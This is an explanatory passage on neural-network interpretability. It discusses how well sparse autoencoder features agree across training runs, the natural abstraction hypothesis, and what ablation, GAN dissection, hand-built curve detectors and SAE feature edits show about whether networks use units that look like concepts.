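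Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They generated the data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. Across repeated runs, SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently from run to run.

In GPT-2, the space of the unstable features is much less compact, with an effective size of about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions. A random space of that size would capture about 60 per cent of an arbitrary direction's squared length, so researchers should compare the agreement between runs with that figure rather than with zero.

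If the same thing happens in an image network, two SAEs might divide a continuous range of colours at different points. One could have features for red and yellow, while the other has features for orange and yellow-green. Both SAEs would then show that the network represents colour, but no single shade would have a feature in both.

Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the two controls by training SAEs repeatedly on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable across runs, although explanations of the features could still score highly. Repeated training therefore showed a difference between trained and random networks that explanation scores might not show.

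Stability isn't enough to show that features describe the network either, since an SAE that used the same frozen random directions in every run would be perfectly stable. Methods that make SAEs agree by restricting them, including one for image networks that ties directions to typical examples in the data, therefore need separate evidence that their features describe the network.

### More data and the same starting point

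Perhaps SAEs would learn more of the same features if they were trained on more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. The table gives the percentage of features shared with the 500-million-token SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

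| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Rectifier and sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction at the smaller sizes was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, and explanation scores were sometimes higher with less data. So an SAE can do well on the usual tests long before its individual features stabilize.

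These figures measure how features change with the amount of data, not with the random starting weights. The SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, such as 2782. That would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated random weights.

If they did start from the same weights, some of the agreement could come from that shared start, and the 2.2 per cent would, if anything, overstate how much two independent SAEs would agree. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about another study, whose SAEs for different layers all started from the same random seed.

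Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different fractions of the data will eventually agree as the total amount of data grows, if the training objective has only one best set of features and training finds it. Runs on the same data disagree, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers expect different networks to learn similar features because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It predicts that a wide range of learners will converge on similar concepts. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that leaves out most details but keeps what helps predict things elsewhere. For example, a gear has a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is usually enough to predict what the rest of the machine will do.

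The hypothesis is that such short summaries of the world exist, that people's concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many other learners will find them too. A weaker version is only that the number of useful abstractions is limited, so a network's concepts are likely to include many of ours.

If networks tend to learn the same abstractions that people use, units that look like concepts should be fairly common, and viewers should often be right to recognise them. Curve detectors fit this prediction well, since researchers found them in networks of different designs. The disagreement between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is weaker evidence against the idea than it may seem, because those SAEs all describe the same network. Their differences reflect how each one divides up that network's activations, not what different networks learn.

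If different networks learned the same feature, that would suggest the feature is more than an accident of one training run. It would not show that people have named the feature correctly, or that they use the concept at all. Networks could all learn a texture that nobody has a word for. Olah and colleagues were unfamiliar with the high-low frequency detectors they found.

Shared training data is a rival explanation for convergence. Many image networks learn from ImageNet, which has over a hundred dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so it would be unsurprising if they all developed detailed dog features. Independently trained networks may also learn the same mistake, such as "dumbbell held by an arm" if nearly every photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm. Captions and class labels add human concepts to the data, so the networks' agreement with people comes partly from them.

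Under the hypothesis, convergence does come from the data in one sense, because the structure of the world makes some summaries useful. The rival explanation is that networks agree because of how people selected, framed and labelled the photographs. To tell these apart, researchers could train networks of different designs on separately collected images without labels or captions, and test whether the same features appear. One collection might show dumbbells mostly in use and another mostly on racks. If networks trained on each collection developed a feature for the dumbbell alone, the arms in the photographs could not explain it.

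If networks failed to converge on the same features, the result would be harder to interpret. Under the hypothesis, a learner that has never encountered snow may lack the concept, so supporters can attribute many differences between networks to differences in their data. To make the prediction testable, they would have to specify in advance which features two datasets should both produce.

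## Whether networks use the units that look like concepts

A unit could respond to dogs in every network that researchers train and still have no effect on their output. Its activation affects the output only through the weights that later layers apply to it. If those weights are close to zero, or if the unit's effects along different paths cancel out, removing the unit barely changes the output.

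Two units can also stand in for each other. Suppose units $u_1$ and $u_2$ both output 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and later layers compute the score for "dog" as

$$S = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - u_1 - u_2).$$

A photograph of a dog gets a score of 1. The score stays at 1 if a researcher switches off just one of the two units and falls to 0 only if both are off, so the network needs at least one of them, but it can be either.

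Pictures and selectivity scores describe what activates a unit, so they can't distinguish these cases. For that, researchers need ablation or other interventions.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the most class-selective units are also the most important. They used a small network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero (one whole channel at a time in the convolutional networks) and measured how much the error on test images rose. Their selectivity score was essentially the same ratio of average activations as CCMAS.

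For the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. The early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, selective channels mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the images that activate them most, "may be misleading".

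Gale and colleagues found that CCMAS is a poor measure of whether a unit detects a class, which could explain part of this result. But Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units with information about several classes.

They tested selectivity only for whole classes and left open whether the result applies to simpler features. It may not apply to orientation. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study by Ukita in which removing orientation-selective units lowered accuracy more than removing units with little orientation selectivity.

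### What the average hides

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied to Morcos and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but pointed out that this figure is an average over all classes.

In a classifier with 100 classes and 50 test images per class, switching off one unit might cause five more errors on one class and change nothing else. Accuracy on that class falls by $5/50 = 10$ percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only $5/5{,}000 = 0.1$ points. A unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, with the errors spread evenly across many classes, would look twice as important by that measure, although no class depends on it much.

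Zhou and colleagues found cases like this in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit's top images showed beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Over 365 classes, an average loss of 0.2 points adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the total. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for waterfalls, and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs.

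For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure needs some caution, because chance will account for part of the loss in the worst-hit of 365 classes. With 200 test images per class, if an ablation changed 10 per cent of the answers at random, equally often for better and for worse, the unluckiest class would lose 6 or 7 points. Losses of 23 and 50 points are far too large to explain this way.

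Zhou and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain the damage to the worst-hit class. They rotated the layer's activations at random, removed one of the resulting directions, and rotated back. Removing a random direction damaged the worst-hit class less than removing a unit did, with that class chosen the same way in both cases. Class-specific information is therefore more concentrated in this network's units than in random directions.

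It is less clear how well selectivity predicts the damage. The 2018 review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss for any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

In another test, a unit's match with human concepts did help predict what the network used it for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's Network Dissection scores, which class the network's accuracy would fall most on if they removed the unit. They trained it on units from three networks, and it was right for about 39 per cent of the units in two others. A random guess among the 365 classes would be right 0.3 per cent of the time, though always giving the most common answer would do somewhat better.

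The two sides' measurements are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues themselves say. To judge whether a network uses a unit as a sign of a bed, the relevant evidence is the loss in accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels, and overall accuracy is of very little use.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training instead of ablating units. They report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that networks don't need to learn class-selective units, and that learning them sometimes impairs performance. This is a good reason not to assume that image recognition in general requires selective units. But a network trained in the ordinary way may still depend on the selective units it has learned, so the result doesn't undermine the finding about the bed unit.

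### Removing trees from generated images

A classifier trained to name places has no output for trees, so if a researcher switches off a unit that responds to trees, the effect is visible only in the scores for places that tend to have trees. A network that generates images is easier to test, because the researcher can check whether the trees are still in the picture.

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. It learns from a second network trained to distinguish the generator's images from photographs. The generators in this study produced images of churches, conference rooms and other scenes.

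The researchers used a separate network to label every pixel of the generated images, and matched units to objects by IoU, much as in Network Dissection. They then forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a high constant. For trees, the average causal effect of a set of units is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{off}})],$$

where $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the two altered images and $s$ is 1 where the labels show a tree and 0 elsewhere. If trees appear at 30 per cent of the tested positions with the units on and at 5 per cent with them off, the effect is 0.25. (Bau and colleagues also divide by how common the object is, so that they can compare objects.)

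Switching off tree units removed trees from the images of churches and left the buildings in place. However, the researchers had searched for units with a large effect on trees, so they could expect some success. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), provides a better test because it ranked units only by how well their activations matched trees. Removing the top 20 reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 per cent across 10,000 images, which looked about as realistic as before. Matching activations to trees therefore found units that help to produce them. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the network can also produce trees without those units.

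Another experiment in *GAN Dissection* tested whether pictures of units can predict their effects. The researchers looked at the top ten images for each of 512 units and picked 20 units whose images had visible flaws. They then switched these units off and measured the realism of the generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones.

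| Units switched off | FID | People who found the altered image more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 units chosen for flaws | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

This is strong evidence that the top images pointed to units that cause the flaws. But the random baseline is a little too easy to beat, because the researchers used images in which the flawed units were highly active, and randomly chosen units may have been mostly inactive there. Switching off an inactive unit changes nothing. A fairer comparison would have used units that were equally active in the same images.

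In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units for each kind of object removed most people, curtains and windows, but only shrank tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that conference rooms always contain chairs. Twenty units may also have been too few. In a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so switching off 20 would leave 45.

Forcing the door units on made the network add doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each building, but not to the sky or trees. Later layers combine the units' activations with information about the surroundings and sometimes suppress the door altogether, so the units alone don't determine whether a door appears.

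A generator is easier to study than a classifier because its output is visible and it has to represent everything needed to draw the scene. A classifier can ignore whatever doesn't help it tell classes apart, so finding units for trees in a generator doesn't establish that a classifier has them. An autoencoder is more similar to a generator than a classifier is, because its decoder also turns a code into an image. Bau and colleagues suggest applying their method to variational autoencoders, which can generate new images as well as reconstruct existing ones.

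### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Ablation can show that a unit matters, but not that researchers understand how it works. *Curve Circuits* tests this understanding with hand-built curve detectors, whose weights Cammarata and colleagues chose to follow their account of how InceptionV1 builds curves out of lines and edges. These detectors approximately matched the original units across a range of radii and orientations.

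A description with a serious mistake would probably have failed this test. If it had put the negative weights in the wrong places, for example, the artificial units would have responded to the wrong orientations. The result shows that the described method is enough to detect curves, but other methods might produce similar responses, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses this one still comes mainly from its weights.

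Similar responses to drawn curves are also no guarantee that the rest of InceptionV1 would work with the artificial units. That depends on how much accuracy they preserve when they replace the originals. A natural measure is the share of the lost accuracy that they restore,

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{rebuilt}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

If accuracy were 70 per cent with the original units, 67 per cent with them switched off and 69 per cent with the replacements, $R$ would be two thirds. The comparison of responses can't provide this figure, because two sets of units could respond alike to simple drawings but differently to photographs.

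*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* extends the idea to whole vision transformers by replacing their computations with SAE features, including features for curves. It uses thousands of learned features instead of a few weights set by hand. This covers much more of the network but is a weaker test of human understanding, because learned features can reproduce a computation even if people have labelled them wrongly.

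### Editing SAE features

If a concept lies in a direction across many units, switching off a single unit removes a part of it, along with parts of other concepts. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, therefore edit SAE features instead. An SAE never reconstructs a network's activations $x$ perfectly, so they first record the error. They then change one feature's activation from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, reconstruct the activations again and add the error back. Everything but the change to the chosen feature cancels out:

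$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Suppose $x = (3, 1)$ and a feature with direction $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ has an activation of 2. Switching the feature off gives $x' = (3 - 1.2,\; 1 - 1.6) = (1.8, -0.6)$. If the researchers left out the SAE's reconstruction error, the edit would also remove everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and they couldn't tell which change had affected the output.

Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP whose top images suggested blue feathers. When they suppressed it for a photograph of a blue jay, a bird classifier changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a feature for sand throughout a beach scene. A classifier that labels each part of the image then relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", and its other labels hardly changed.

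Stevens and colleagues take such examples as proof that the features have a causal role. The examples are good evidence that the features influence the classifier's answer, but weaker evidence that the labels are correct. Clark's nutcracker may already have been the classifier's second choice, in which case any edit that lowered the blue jay's score enough would have produced the same answer. One could test the label by checking whether the scores of other blue birds also fall, and whether an equally large edit in a random direction leaves the answer unchanged.

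Neither example has such a baseline, which matters because Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random sparse autoencoders could sometimes edit a language model about as well as trained ones.

### Turning an edited representation back into an image

Gu and colleagues combined this kind of edit with the main advantage of generators, which is that people can see the output. They multiplied a feature's activation by a chosen factor in the image patches where it was most active. A separately trained decoder then turned the edited DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 representation back into an image.

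The images that most strongly activated one feature all showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also flying with their tails spread. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter without changing the pose, which suggests that the feature represents the colour.

They also gave edited images to the language model in their prediction test, alongside the photographs with high and low activations. This improved its accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network, by at most 1.8 percentage points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent.

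The decoder can't work from the network's single summary vector for a whole image, so Gu and colleagues edited a feature of that vector by finding the patch features that most influence it and changing them together. As a simple baseline, they moved the same patches directly along the gradient, the direction that raises the target feature fastest.

They compared the two methods on 128 features, with five bird photographs for each. The gradient worked only for edits smaller than about 1 per cent of the overall size of the patch activations. With larger edits, the images began to degrade and the target feature responded less. With combined patch features, the response kept rising until the edit reached about 20 per cent of that size.

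Both methods also changed features that the researchers hadn't targeted. Combining more than 32 patch features caused smaller side effects, relative to the change in the target, than following the gradient did. Edits that used few patch features were less selective, partly because the most influential patch feature was an "Elsewhere" feature of the kind Fel and colleagues had described.

This comparison shows that the method is better than an obvious alternative, but not that the SAE's directions are better than random ones. Also, a gradient is only reliable for small steps.

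Gu and colleagues also checked whether each edit moved its target feature in the intended direction. Edits to features of the summary vector did so in 87.0 per cent of cases, but edits to patch features did so in only 64.4 per cent. An edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time. The researchers conclude that control over the features is not exact, and attribute this partly to the SAEs and the decoder.

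These images are also harder to interpret because the decoder, though trained to produce images from the network's activations, isn't part of the network. If strengthening a feature produces a whiter tail, the decoder links that feature to white tails, but the original network may or may not use it to classify birds. The decoder can also add plausible details of its own, much like the generator networks that make optimised images look realistic.

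### The limits of ablation and editing

Ablating a unit may give later layers activations they never received in training. Suppose a unit outputs between 9 and 11 for every image. Setting it to zero may change the network's output a lot, even if the network makes no use of the differences between 9 and 11. That change would show that the network depends on the unit's usual value, but not that it uses the unit to recognise anything.

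Researchers sometimes set a unit to its average instead of zero, but Morcos and colleagues found that this did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. A likely reason is that many units are usually off. If a unit outputs 0 for 95 per cent of images and 10 for the rest, its average is 0.5, a value the next layer never receives from it, whereas it usually receives 0. Strong edits to SAE features also risk producing values that later layers don't normally receive, as the collapsing images in Gu and colleagues' experiment illustrate.

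An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because other units may perform the same function. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that several units can represent the same feature, and that performance could be restored to within 4 percentage points of the original even after about 80 per cent of the filters in the most important layers were removed.

Removing units in groups can reveal effects that are hidden when other units compensate for a single missing one. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most for a class, choosing them one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten such units lowered it by more than 40 points, while removing random groups had almost no effect. But a layer with 512 units has more than $10^{35}$ possible sets of 20, too many to test, so researchers have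 to rely on a search that may miss the units that compensate.

Even a large and specific effect doesn't prove that a unit's label is exact. The bed unit might respond to pillows or white fabric, and removing it would still make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms and youth hostels. The problem is worse with polysemantic units. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, removing it may well damage the recognition of cats, and someone who measured only that would wrongly conclude that the unit represents only cats.

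The pattern of damage from removing a unit can help researchers choose between labels for it if they state their predictions first. If the unit responds to white fabric, removing the unit should also hurt recognition of laundries. If it responds to beds, removing it should not affect recognition of laundries, but should hurt recognition of bedrooms with dark bedding as much as those with white sheets.
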